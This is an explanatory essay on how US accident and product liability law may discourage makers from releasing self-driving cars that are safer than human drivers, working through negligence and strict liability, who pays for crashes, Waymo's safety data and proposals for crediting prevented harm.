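# Liability rules that discourage replacing human error with safer machines

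## How accident law assigns the cost of an error

Accident law is the part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that determines who pays for unintentional injuries. The injured person sues, and a judge or jury decides whether the defendant owes damages. Courts built much of this law around individuals' mistakes, such as a careless turn at a junction. Machines now make some of these decisions instead, which may reduce the total number of mistakes but shifts the blame for those that remain from many people to the one company that designed the machine. Since the 1980s, some lawyers have argued that this shift can discourage companies from releasing machines that would reduce total harm.

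### The same crash with and without a driver

A pedestrian steps onto a crossing at dusk. A driver who is looking at a phone brakes too late and breaks the pedestrian's hip. Treatment, lost wages and pain come to $100,000. The pedestrian sues the driver for negligence. Under this rule, the driver is liable only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The pedestrian has to prove that failure, which is easy here because the driver was looking at a phone. The driver's liability insurer runs the defence and pays the claim, up to the limit of the policy. The carmaker normally isn't involved, since nothing was wrong with the car.

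Now suppose the car on the same road is self-driving. Its software identifies the pedestrian a second too late, and the injury is the same. Nobody in the car was careless, because nobody was driving. The pedestrian sues the company that designed the driving system, claiming that it designed or tested the software negligently and that the car was a defective product. The second claim falls under product liability, the law that holds makers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products. If either claim succeeds, the company or its insurer pays.

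Such a change of defendant would apply to most crashes. Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, cite a federal survey of 5,471 crashes that attributed the primary cause to the driver in 5,096 and to the vehicle in 130.

Suits already follow this pattern. Jenifer Hanki, a cyclist in San Francisco, filed a *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (2025) against Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and its parent company Alphabet. Hanki alleges that a passenger getting out of a stopped Waymo car opened a door into the bicycle lane, throwing her against a second Waymo car that had moved into the lane. Her claims include negligence and strict product liability, and she says that a feature meant to alert passengers to approaching cyclists failed. Although a passenger opened the door, Hanki named only the two companies as defendants,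 along with thirty unidentified others. If the cars had been ordinary taxis, the defendants would probably have included the passenger and both drivers.

Waymo acts as the legal operator in every market it serves, even in Austin and Atlanta, where Uber handles the fleet's logistics, according to *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes. Liability for other crashes is harder to assign. In October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw the victim into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing blame for what AI systems do, treats Cruise as the relevant defendant in product liability because its software controlled what the robotaxi did after the collision.

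### Fault, defects and the risk-utility test

The formula American lawyers learn for reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, where Judge Learned Hand held that a defendant breaches the duty of care by omitting a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of injury (P) times the size of the loss (L). Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, points out that P has to mean the drop in probability that the precaution brings, since few precautions remove a risk altogether. If a $50 precaution would have cut the chance of a $100,000 injury by one in a thousand, it would have saved $100 on average, so omitting it was negligent. A driver who takes every precaution the formula requires owes nothing for a crash that happens anyway.

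Under strict liability, defendants pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that courts apply this rule mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

Product liability was at first close to the strict rule. A paper on driverless cars from Brookings, a Washington research institute, traces this approach to a 1963 ruling of the California Supreme Court. Two years later the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of case law, included it in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. A seller became liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even after taking all possible care. The *Restatement (Third)*, which followed in the late 1990s, treats three kinds of defect separately.

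A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design. In a hypothetical example from Brookings, a company accidentally ships one car with a flawed prototype of its braking software. A design defect is a danger in the design itself, so it is present in every copy of the product. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a foreseeable risk, which is why Mercedes-Benz told buyers of an automatic braking system to keep watching the traffic while the system was on.

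For design defects, courts often apply a risk-utility test to decide whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost. In an example from Brookings, a car hands control back to its driver at short notice, and the driver reacts too slowly. The injured person argues that the system should have given an earlier warning. The maker answers that this would have required very costly sensors and gained almost no time. In FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks*, a litigator named Gober said the jury's question is whether there was a safer alternative design when the company produced the vehicle.

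This test looks much like Hand's formula. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a paper on law and AI, describes how "strict" product liability has drifted towards negligence for design and warning defects but remains truly strict for manufacturing defects. Copying software introduces few errors, so a fault in a driving system will nearly always be a design fault, and the pedestrian in the second crash has to prove more than that the car hit them. However, some courts have imposed strict liability in self-driving cases, according to *Self Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations*, a May 2026 survey by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Legislatures had by then adopted neither that rule nor a proposed "reasonable computer driver" standard.

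### What economists ask of accident law

Economists judge these rules by the total cost they produce. Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic study of accidents, took it as axiomatic in 1970 that accident law should chiefly reduce the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. Driving everywhere at walking pace would prevent most road deaths, but hardly anyone would accept the delay. In *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, Gillette and Krier (1990) adopt the same aim for managing risk in general but add that who bears the risks also matters.

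Shavell writes the sum as x + p(x)h, where x is what the injurer spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h is the harm. The following figures are invented and cover 10,000 miles of driving and the $100,000 injury.

| Care taken | Cost of care | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1.0% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Ordinary | $300 | 0.4% | $400 | $700 |
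| Extreme | $600 | 0.2% | $200 | $800 |

Ordinary care gives the lowest total. A driver under strict liability pays for both the care and the harm, as shown in the last column, and so chooses ordinary care. A driver under the negligence rule also chooses it, because ordinary care costs $300 and brings no liability, while taking none costs $1,000 in expected damages. This holds if courts set the standard of care correctly. If they sometimes find careful people negligent by mistake, people may take too much care in order to avoid liability.

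The two rules differ in how much driving they encourage. Under strict liability, another 10,000 miles costs the driver $700, the same as it costs society. Under negligence, it costs a careful driver only $300, and pedestrians bear the remaining $400 of risk. The driver will therefore make trips that are worth $350 or $500 to him but cost society $700. Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980) introduced this distinction between the level of care and the level of activity. Economists say that people internalise a harm when they bear its cost and so take it into account. Under negligence, the careful driver in the table does not internalise the $400.

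Weil also considers the choice of mode, such as making a trip in a heavy SUV rather than a compact car. The SUV is much more likely to kill a pedestrian it hits, but courts do not call it negligent merely to drive one, so its careful owner pays nothing for the added danger. Letting a machine drive is also a choice of mode, and courts rarely compare the options there either. Weil quotes Richard Posner, a judge and a leading defender of Hand's formula, who did not expect courts to weigh the safety of railways against that of canals but suggested that making railways liable might move traffic to canals. Shavell also lists research and development among the things that would be difficult to build into a standard of negligence. A driver who keeps driving when a safer machine is on sale, or a carmaker that never develops one, is therefore unlikely to lose a suit on that ground.

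Strict liability gives victims less reason to limit how often they expose themselves to danger, because it compensates them fully. Shavell concludes that none of the usual liability rules leads both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity.

Most drivers meet these incentives through an insurer. If the insurer can see how careful each customer is, it can set the premium equal to the expected harm, p(x)h, and the customer has the same reason to take care as someone without insurance. If it cannot, full cover would weaken that incentive, and policies typically leave part of the risk with the customer. Insurers are still working out terms for driverless cars, since standard policies were not written with them in mind. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that insurers have begun to charge for robotaxis by the mile, which makes the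 premium depend on how much the car is driven as well as how carefully.

Economists call injurers judgment-proof when they cannot pay some or all of the damages they owe, and the part they cannot pay does not deter them. The liability system is also expensive to run. Shavell reports estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim. He reasons that if nobody needed an incentive to be careful, ordinary insurance would be the better way to compensate people.

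### Diffuse and concentrated error

Human error is diffuse. When thousands of drivers look at their phones, their mistakes are separate, and each driver is liable for a small part of the total harm. Machine error is concentrated, because a fault in driving software is present in every car that runs it, and all the crashes it causes can be traced to one maker. Gober described an example from Austin, where several robotaxis drove past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Gober conceded that human drivers break the same law every day, each for their own reasons, but said the robotaxis did it because seemingly nobody had told the system not to.

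In *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law* (1986), Peter Huber, a lawyer trained as an engineer, drew a related distinction between public and private risk. Huber describes public risks as centrally produced or mass-produced, broadly distributed, often remote in time, and "largely outside the individual risk bearer's direct understanding and control". Examples include large power plants, jumbo jets and mass-produced vaccines. Private risks either come from nature or are local, arise in separate units and are under personal control. Huber's examples include wood stoves and car travel.

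Self-driving cars move the risk of car travel towards the public end of the range between private and public risk. That risk was never wholly private, because ordinary cars are also mass-produced and a pedestrian on a crossing has no control over a driver who is using a phone. Huber granted in a footnote, which Gillette and Krier quote, that risks "come in a continuum, not in two neat categories". Gillette and Krier's own example of a risk that is hard to classify is the smog from thousands of private cars.

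### The five premises

Huber complained that courts burden new public risks more heavily than the older, often greater risks that the new ones would replace, and that this makes people less safe. Gillette and Krier set out this view to dispute it. Marchant and Lindor raise a similar worry about self-driving cars, while Brookings expects courts to handle the new cases without delaying the technology. The general form of the argument has five premises.

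1. Those who cause human error bear only part of its cost. The careful driver in the table leaves $400 of risk with pedestrians, and a judgment-proof driver leaves more.
2. Makers bear the full cost of machine error, or more. They would bear more if juries set damages above the harm, or blamed them for crashes that no reasonable design would have avoided.
3. Makers get no credit for the harm their machines prevent. If a fleet prevents nine injuries and causes one, its maker faces a suit over the one and nobody pays it for the nine.
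4. Makers respond by delaying safer machines, withholding them or charging too much for them.
5. Relief from liability would gain more safety than it loses.

Each premise can fail separately, and the size of each effect matters as much as its direction. An activity's charged share is the part of its harm that the people who choose the activity pay for or suffer themselves. Suppose that, for a given amount of travel, human drivers cause $100 of harm and a machine would cause $30, so switching would save $70. If drivers have a charged share of 20 per cent, they bear $20, and a maker that has to recover the whole $30 in its price is at a $10 disadvantage. If their share is 50 per cent, they bear $50, and the machine is $20 cheaper when only the cost of harm is counted. In that case, premises 1, 2 and 3 can all be true and the maker still has no reason to hold the machine back.

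Premise 2 fails if injured people can rarely prove a design defect. Premise 4 fails if companies expect enough profit to release their machines anyway. Even if the other four premises hold, premise 5 is open to doubt, because the damages that discourage a company from releasing a safer car also give it a reason to fix the car's remaining faults.

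## What human drivers and machine makers pay for the harm they cause

The first two premises compare what drivers pay for the harm they cause with what a maker would pay for the harm its machines cause. Road crashes are a good test because the US government regularly estimates their cost and who pays it.

### Who pays for crashes now

The newest federal estimate of the cost of crashes is for 2019, when they killed 36,500 people and injured 4.5 million. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) puts the economic cost at $340 billion. The study, done for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, counts medical care, lost work, damaged property, legal costs and the traffic jams that crashes cause. Adding a value for lost life and health brings the total to $1.37 trillion.

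The larger figure depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. Economists infer this value from what people pay for safer products, or from the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. Blincoe and colleagues put the cost of each death at $11.3 million, up from about $9 million in the federal figures for 2010. Using the lower and higher values of life they consider plausible changes the total for 2019 to $869 billion and $1.76 trillion, respectively. Annual deaths rose after 2019 but have since fallen back to about the same number. Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* (2026) gives NHTSA's early estimate for 2025 as 36,640.

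Of the $340 billion in economic costs, private insurers paid 54 per cent, victims 23 per cent and governments 9 per cent. Third parties, such as employers and people stuck in traffic, bore the other 14 per cent. The insurers' share includes health insurance and the cover that people buy for damage to their own cars, so not all of it was paid on behalf of the person at fault.

The remaining trillion dollars is lost life and health, which nobody else can bear for the victim. A court can order the person at fault to pay compensation, but the law professor Bryant Walker Smith concludes in *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017) that most of the total burden stays with the victims and the people close to them.

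Liability insurers' payouts are a better measure of what drivers pay for harming others. Blincoe and colleagues put these at $109.5 billion for 2018, or about 8 per cent of the total harm in 2019. Even that is slightly too high, because it includes some payments to policyholders for their own injuries.

Motor insurance of all kinds covers the smallest share of losses from the worst injuries. It pays about 86 per cent of the medical costs and lost work from minor injuries, but only 12 per cent of those from deaths, or roughly $160,000 per death. The same study values the loss from each death at $11.3 million.

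### Why victims collect so little from drivers

Nearly every state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, but the minimums are small. In 2016, according to Smith, most states required only $25,000 of cover per death. Some have since raised their minimums by small amounts. In January 2025, California went from $15,000 to $30,000 for one person's injury or death. Few drivers could pay damages beyond their cover themselves. The median American household had a net worth of $69,000 in 2011, and the law may protect much of that from claims.

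Many drivers don't have even the minimum. The Insurance Research Council's *One in Three Drivers are Either Uninsured or Underinsured in the U.S* (2025) estimates that 15.4 per cent of drivers had no insurance in 2023, up from the 12.6 per cent that Smith gives for 2012. The council, which insurers support, found that the rate ranged from 5.7 per cent in Maine to 28.2 per cent in Mississippi. Another 18 per cent of drivers had some insurance but not enough to cover the injuries they caused, up from 10.6 per cent in 2017, according to the council's *Uninsured and Underinsured Motorists*.

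All these drivers are at least partly judgment-proof, and Smith points out that this is why many people with a good legal claim never sue.

The car rental business gives a rough idea of how much compensation victims fail to collect from drivers. About a dozen states made rental companies pay when their customers negligently injured someone, until Congress abolished the rule in 2005. The industry said the rule cost it more than $100 million a year, and Smith infers that victims probably could not have collected that money from the drivers. The industry was lobbying against the rule at the time, so it had a reason to choose a high figure.

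Premise 1 is therefore well supported for private motorists. It is weaker for people who drive for a living, because employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work. A parcel company, for example, already pays for its drivers' careless crashes and has the money to do so. If it replaced those drivers with machines, its charged share would rise much less than a private motorist's.

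### When moving the bill to a maker makes a difference

Suppose a driver pays $500 a year for liability insurance, and her insurer pays all of it to the people she injures. She then buys a self-driving car that causes the same injuries, but the maker compensates the victims. The maker raises the car's price by $500 for each year of use, and she cancels her liability insurance. Her total costs and the victims' compensation are unchanged, so making the maker liable has not made the car less attractive.

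In practice, the buyer might notice the higher price and overlook the lower premium. Smith suggests that makers could avoid this by charging by the month or mile instead of all at once when they sell the car. Otherwise, the machine is at a disadvantage only if its users pay for a larger share of the harm it causes than drivers pay of the harm they cause.

Comparing drivers with machine makers requires counting the injuries that drivers do to themselves. Someone who drives into a tree has no one to sue and bears the loss, so this harm is already internalised. Blincoe and colleagues attribute 55 per cent of deaths and about 36 per cent of total harm to crashes involving a single vehicle. These figures include some harm to passengers and pedestrians, but omit the harm drivers do to themselves when they cause collisions with other cars.

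As a rough guess, a quarter of the harm from driving falls on the driver who causes it. Health insurers and governments pay many of these drivers' hospital bills, but medical care is only about 2 per cent of the total harm. Adding the 8 per cent that liability insurers pay gives human drivers a charged share of about 33 per cent. Injuries that careless drivers cause to other drivers count towards this share only to the extent that insurers pay for them, because the injured person didn't make the choice that caused the harm.

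The same reasoning applies to people who ride in self-driving cars. If the maker doesn't compensate them for an injury, they bear the loss. If it does, they receive compensation that they paid for in the price of the car. Either way, the harm counts towards the machine's charged share.

Let H be the harm that human drivers cause over a given amount of travel, and M the harm that machines would cause over the same distance. Let a_h and a_m be the charged shares of the two. A person choosing between them faces a cost of a_h × H for driving and a_m × M for using the machine. Liability favours the human driver when

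a_m × M > a_h × H, which is the same as a_m / a_h > H / M.

If the machine is 15 per cent safer, M is 0.85 × H, so a_m must be more than 1 / 0.85, or about 1.18, times a_h. If it is 82 per cent safer, M is 0.18 × H, and a_m must be more than about 5.6 times a_h. The table also covers a machine that is 50 per cent safer and applies these ratios to two estimates of the human share.

| Machine | Its harm per $100 of human harm | a_m / a_h must exceed | a_m must exceed, if a_h is 8% | a_m must exceed, if a_h is 33% |
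|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% safer | $85 | 1.18 | 9% | 39% |
| 50% safer | $50 | 2.0 | 16% | 66% |
| 82% safer | $18 | 5.6 | 44% | 183% |

The case against liability looks much stronger when drivers' own injuries are left out, as they are in the 8 per cent estimate. On that estimate, even a machine 82 per cent safer than people would be at a disadvantage if its maker had to pay for half the harm it caused. With those injuries included, the same machine would be at a disadvantage only if its maker had to pay for more than 183 per cent of the harm. For that to happen, courts would have to award far more than the harm, or make the company pay for many crashes that its machines did not cause.

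Suppose the maker of a machine that is only 15 per cent safer than human drivers has to pay for all the harm the machine causes, as some proposals for self-driving cars would require. Human drivers bear $33 of every $100 of harm they cause. The machine would cause $85 of harm instead of $100, but its users would pay the full $85 through its price, so liability would make the safer choice $52 more expensive. Under the same rule, users of the machine that is 82 per cent safer would pay $18, which is $15 less than drivers bear.

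The penalty therefore affects machines that are only modestly safer than people the most. Even so, if machines that were 15 per cent safer did all the driving in the United States, they would prevent about $205 billion of harm a year at 2019 levels.

### How much safer Waymo's cars are

Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune reported the company's analysis, which covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

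Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin in an earlier analysis by the company, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They counted crashes regardless of who was to blame. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 92 per cent fewer involving pedestrians.

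Waymo's own researchers compared its crash rate with that of human drivers, and part of the comparison rests on an estimate. Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA, but Blincoe and colleagues estimate that the police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes. Researchers who calculate a human crash rate from police records therefore have to add the missing crashes. If they add too many, Waymo's cars will look safer than they are.

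There is also too little data on deaths. NHTSA counted 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2024. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would not be enough to show that Waymo's cars cause 82 per cent fewer. This matters because the condition above depends on the cost of all the harm, not on the number of injury crashes, and deaths account for about 30 per cent of the total harm in the federal study.

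A machine's safety advantage also depends on which human driver it replaces. The average includes drunk drivers, and Blincoe and colleagues attribute 21 per cent of total harm to crashes that alcohol caused. Very roughly, then, a driver who is always sober causes $79 of harm for every $100 that the average driver causes. A machine that causes $18 of harm is still 77 per cent safer than the sober driver. But a machine that is 15 per cent safer than average causes $85, so it would be slightly more dangerous than the sober driver.

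Smith also points out that the alternative to a self-driving car may be a person in a new car that brakes automatically in an emergency. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re made a comparison of this kind in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), using liability insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. From Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims, the researchers calculated that human drivers would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance. Waymo therefore had 88 per cent fewer property claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Compared with people driving recent models, it had 86 per cent fewer property claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

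These figures are especially useful for testing premise 2 because they count how often someone demanded money from the company. Injured people have more reason to claim against Waymo, which can afford to pay, than against a driver with $25,000 of cover, yet Waymo received far fewer claims. It would pay more per mile than human drivers do only if each injury claim cost about thirteen times as much. That is possible, since Smith's table of jury verdicts shows much larger awards in successful product cases than in ordinary driving cases. With only two injury claims, one expensive case would change the result.

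### A bigger slice of a smaller pie

Carmakers now pay for only a small part of the harm from crashes. Smith expects that if machines did the driving, makers would pay a larger share of a smaller total, and says it is unclear whether they would pay more overall than now.

Suppose carmakers now pay for $5 of every $100 of harm, an invented figure. If their share rose to 54 per cent, their total bill would increase unless the machines prevented more than 90 per cent of the harm. But a higher bill for makers doesn't by itself put the machines at a disadvantage, because their customers no longer have to insure themselves as drivers.

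Makers may also have to pay for more harm than their machines cause. In one of Smith's examples, a driver with little insurance runs a stop sign and hits a self-driving car. If a careful person had been driving the second car, its injured passengers would probably have had nobody else to sue. Because a machine was driving, they can argue that it should have seen the other car coming and avoided it. If that argument succeeds, the maker pays for harm that the careless driver's insurance doesn't cover.

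Smith estimates how much all this would add to the cost of travel. Smith assumes that every vehicle in the country drives itself, that people travel as far as they do now, and that crashes would cost $975 billion a year if the machines were no safer than people. Smith also assumes that the industry pays 54 per cent of this cost, a percentage borrowed from the insurers' share of economic costs, and calls the choice essentially arbitrary. The last column subtracts the roughly $520 that the average motorist paid for liability insurance in 2013.

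| Reduction in crash costs | Liability cost per mile | Added cost after subtracting drivers' liability insurance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 cents | 12 cents |
| 20% | 13 cents | 9 cents |
| 50% | 8 cents | 4 cents |
| 80% | 3 cents | A saving of 1 cent |

On these assumptions, the added cost disappears once the machines are about 74 per cent safer. But the calculation doesn't count the benefit to drivers of avoiding their own injuries, or to riders of being compensated when they are hurt.

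Now assume, as guessed earlier, that a quarter of the harm falls on the person who chose to travel. The maker pays for 54 per cent of the machine's harm, and the machine's riders bear another 11 or 12 per cent in uncompensated injuries. The machine's charged share is therefore about 66 per cent, twice the 33 per cent for human drivers, and the machine would need to be only about 50 per cent safer to avoid the penalty.

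For a machine that is 20 per cent safer, Smith's figures give an added cost of 9 cents a mile. Fuel costs have varied by a similar amount since 1990, between 8 and 18 cents a mile, with little effect on how far Americans drive. Smith also estimates that being able to do something else during the journey could be worth about 38 cents a mile. People might therefore choose the machine despite the penalty, although more would choose it without one.

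The result also depends on which harms the industry has to pay for. Smith includes lost life and health because people may recover more for these from companies than they now do from drivers. If makers paid 54 per cent of the economic costs and nothing else, their liability costs would be about a third as large. A machine about 23 per cent safer than people would then cost its users no more in liability than they now pay for insurance, even without counting drivers' own injuries.

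## Whether prevented accidents count in a maker's favour

When a self-driving car avoids a crash that a human driver would have caused, nobody files a claim, and often nobody notices. The maker's lawsuits all come from the crashes that did happen. Premise 3, that makers get no credit for the harm their machines prevent, is mostly true in court, but buyers give makers some credit by paying more for a safer machine.

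### The people who never come to court

Huber's 1986 essay starts from the assumption, common among judges, that when a court makes a company compensate an injured customer, it also protects everyone else, because companies will take fewer risks. Huber accepts this for plainly antisocial private risks such as drunk driving. A drunk driver who has to pay damages has a reason to stop, and nobody is less safe if he does.

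A vaccine is different, because it harms a few people and protects many more. If damages drive it off the market, the people it would have protected are worse off. Huber argues that future consumers' interests are then directly opposed to those of the people the product has already injured. Huber points out that people who benefit from a product don't sue, and lawyers who work for a share of the damages rarely look for them. The manufacturer can try to speak for them, but Huber thinks it does this badly, because it has every incentive to claim benefits whether or not they exist.

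Huber concludes that when a product removes more risk than it adds, public safety is "best served by absolving the creator of the public risk", even if an injury is real and its cause is known. In Huber's view, a generous society should still compensate the injured, but not at the maker's expense.

The argument relies heavily on two generalisations from an earlier article by Huber, published in 1985. As Gillette and Krier summarise them, newer technologies are usually safer than older ones, and public risks are usually safer than private ones. Flying is safer than driving, for example, and public water supplies are said to be safer than private wells. If new products have to bear costs that older ones don't, people will go back to the older, more dangerous ones.

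These are only tendencies, so someone has to check whether a particular product removes more risk than it adds. Huber wanted expert agencies to do this and courts to respect their decisions, but courts often didn't. In one case that Huber criticises, a court held a chemical company liable for mislabelling a weedkiller, although the Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label and the company could not legally have used another.

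Huber concedes that courts may have reason not to defer to an agency that regulates a product only casually or sporadically. This matters for self-driving cars because American carmakers have traditionally certified for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. A court may therefore have no official comparison with human drivers to rely on. According to Open Road Law Blog's *Driverless vehicles will be here as soon as they are safe enough* (2019), a German government commission proposed such a comparison in 2017, recommending that automated driving be licensed only if it promised less harm than human driving, "a positive balance of risks".

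### Safer than any driver, but still defective

Courts that apply the risk-utility test usually compare a machine with a better version of the same machine rather than with a human driver, because a human driver is not an alternative design. A car can therefore be safer than any human driver and still be defective if a cheap change to its software would have prevented the crash.

Marchant and Lindor think makers will almost always lose this argument. The jury will consider whether engineers could have "tweaked" the system, and the answer will nearly always be yes. The jury is supposed to consider only what the company knew when it built the car, but the crash reveals what was missing, and an expert witness can then testify that the company should have thought of it.

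An invented example shows how this can mislead a jury. Suppose a driving system may meet 5,000 rare situations that its engineers have not prepared it for. Preparing for each one would cost $100,000, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a death that courts value at $10 million. Each fix would save $10,000 on average, so by Hand's formula none is worth making. About five situations will still lead to a death. In each case, the jury will compare a $100,000 fix with a death that has already happened, and the fix will look cheap.

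Marchant and Lindor expect makers to do better when a crash results from a trade-off inherent in the safer design. But arguing that there was such a trade-off did not help General Motors in a series of 1990s lawsuits over pickup trucks with fuel tanks outside the frame. The injured people said this placement made fires more likely in side impacts. The company answered that a tank elsewhere would have been more exposed to other impacts, and that its trucks had an equal or lower rate of deaths in all crashes combined. One jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages, though a Georgia appeals court later ordered a new trial.

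A maker can be held liable for a defect in a safety feature that no law requires. Marchant and Lindor describe a collision with an eighteen-wheel lorry in which a car's passenger airbags failed to inflate and a woman suffered permanent injuries. Federal rules did not yet require those airbags, but a jury found them defective and awarded the woman and her family $18.5 million.

There is a good reason to compare a machine with a better machine. If makers only had to do better than people, a company whose cars were already much safer than human drivers would have no legal reason to fix a known fault, such as driving past stopped school buses.

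### A hundred deaths prevented and ten caused

Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people over a certain distance. Machines driving the same distance prevent all 100 deaths but kill ten other people, in situations that a careful human driver would have handled safely. Each death represents $10 million of harm, and courts award that amount. The maker could have prevented four of the ten deaths by adding a sensor for $20 million, but no affordable change would have prevented the other six.

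| Rule | Deaths the maker pays for | Maker's bill | Would adding the sensor save the maker money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, comparing the whole fleet's record with human drivers' | 0 | $0 | No |
| Negligence, comparing each crash with what a careful human would have done | 10 | $100 million | Yes |
| Negligence, comparing the machine with the best affordable machine | 4 | $40 million | Yes |
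| Strict liability | 10 | $100 million | Yes |
| Strict liability with credit for lives saved, but no payment to the maker | 0 | $0 | No |
| Strict liability with credit for lives saved, and any surplus paid to the maker | 10, less 100 saved | Maker receives $900 million | Yes |

Judging machines by a human standard can mean either of the first two rules. The maker owes nothing if the court looks at the fleet's whole record, because that record is far better than human drivers', but it owes $100 million if the court looks at each crash separately, because a careful person would have avoided all ten.

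A rule that compares the machine with the best affordable one leads the maker to add the sensor, but the families of the other six victims receive nothing. Weil criticises negligence liability for leaving people to bear reasonable risks of this kind.

The two rules that reduce the maker's bill to zero also remove its legal reason to add the sensor. Under the rule that gives credit without payment, the machines could kill another 90 people before the maker owed anything.

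Paying the surplus to the maker would restore the incentive, since each further death would reduce the payment by $10 million. But someone, presumably taxpayers, would have to pay the $900 million. The payment would also depend heavily on an estimate of how many people human drivers would have killed. If the true number were 90 instead of 100, the government would overpay by $100 million, as much as all the harm the machines caused.

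### Three ways to count the benefit

Ariel Porat, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, argues that courts are inconsistent about risks that a careless act reduces, because they count these risks when deciding whether someone was negligent but ignore them when setting damages. His *Misalignments in Tort Law* (2011) gives the example of a doctor choosing between two equally effective treatments. Each has a 1 per cent chance of causing an injury, which would be a $50,000 injury to the left arm under treatment A and a $40,000 injury to the right arm under treatment B.

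The doctor negligently chooses A. For every 100 such patients, this choice on average causes one $50,000 injury and prevents one $40,000 injury. The patients are $10,000 worse off in total, but the doctor owes $50,000. Porat would reduce the damages to $10,000 by subtracting what he calls the offsetting risk.

Porat argues that in practice the overcharge encourages doctors to protect themselves even when this is worse for their patients. A doctor may perform a caesarean when a vaginal birth would be safer for the patient, because patients rarely sue over the harms of a caesarean. If doctors and courts never made mistakes, the overcharge would do no harm, because a careful doctor would choose B and owe nothing.

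The rule would have suited the dispute over the pickup trucks. Suppose the side-mounted tanks caused 50 deaths and prevented 40 that tanks elsewhere on the truck would have caused. If a court found the design negligent, the company would pay each victim's family one-fifth of the usual damages.

Under Porat's rule, the liability of a self-driving car's maker would still depend on whether the court compares the car with human drivers or with a better machine. In the case of the 100 prevented deaths, a comparison with human drivers would cancel the maker's whole liability. If the court instead compared the car with the same car plus the sensor, it would subtract nothing, because leaving out the sensor did not save anyone.

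Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, would judge driving software by the record of the whole fleet. Every car runs the same system, so one crash is weak evidence of how well that system drives. According to NYU Law's *Rules of the Road*, he argues that under established product liability law, a maker may avoid liability if fleet data show that its cars are at least twice as safe as conventional ones. The maker would need test data before selling the cars and would have to warn buyers about the remaining risk, for example by telling them what a year's insurance should cost. It would remain liable for malfunctions such as programming errors, and probably for crashes caused by hackers.

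This proposal would most clearly protect the makers that need it least. A machine 82 per cent safer than people would meet Geistfeld's threshold, but one 15 per cent safer would not, even though liability is most likely to put that kind of machine at a disadvantage.

*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) proposes a human standard for machines that do work a person could have done. The standard would cover an unmanned crane that drops a steel beam in the wrong place, because a human operator could have made the same mistake, but not a crane that tips over because of a structural flaw. A maker that first proved its machine was safer on average than a person would be liable only if the machine acted negligently, regardless of how well it was designed.

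Abbott supports this with an example in which a human driver causes one death per 100 million miles and a machine causes one per billion. If each drives ten billion miles, together they cause 110 deaths. Making the machine ten times safer would reduce the total to 101, while replacing the human with a second copy of the existing machine would reduce it to 20. Abbott therefore accepts a weaker incentive to improve machines in return for faster adoption. This trade is worthwhile only if lower liability leads more people to switch.

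Abbott's rule might protect makers less than it appears to. Abbott assumes that makers now face strict liability, but courts already apply something close to negligence to design defects. Abbott also expects makers to remain liable where a machine does worse than a person would, for instance by driving badly in the rain. In the case of the ten deaths, the crash-by-crash rule would then probably apply, and the maker would owe $100 million, compared with $40 million under the risk-utility test. Abbott's rule would help makers more with crashes that a careful human driver could not have avoided either.

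*Liability for Robots*, an economic study, also favours fault-based rules over product liability, on the grounds that a robot replaces the decisions of a reasonable person. But the study combines negligence with strict liability so that manufacturers still have a reason to develop safer robots.

### Whether makers need a credit

Negligence law already allows courts to weigh the benefits of an action, including benefits to strangers. Simons (2007) argues that courts should also count risks and benefits to people other than the injurer and the victim. On that view, a company is not negligent merely for releasing a machine expected to prevent 100 deaths and cause 10.

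Injured people usually complain that the machine lacked a feature, such as a sensor. If the machine would prevent 100 deaths with or without the sensor, a court is right to ignore those deaths when deciding whether the company should have added it. The prevented deaths become relevant if adding the sensor would have delayed the machine's release.

Suppose the machines cover the distance in the example in a year, and adding the sensor would have taken six months. Human drivers would have killed 50 people during the delay, while machines without the sensor would have killed five. Waiting would have led to 45 more deaths, and the sensor would then have saved four lives a year. A court that considered only the sensor's $20 million price would leave out the larger drawback of adding it, the 45 additional deaths.

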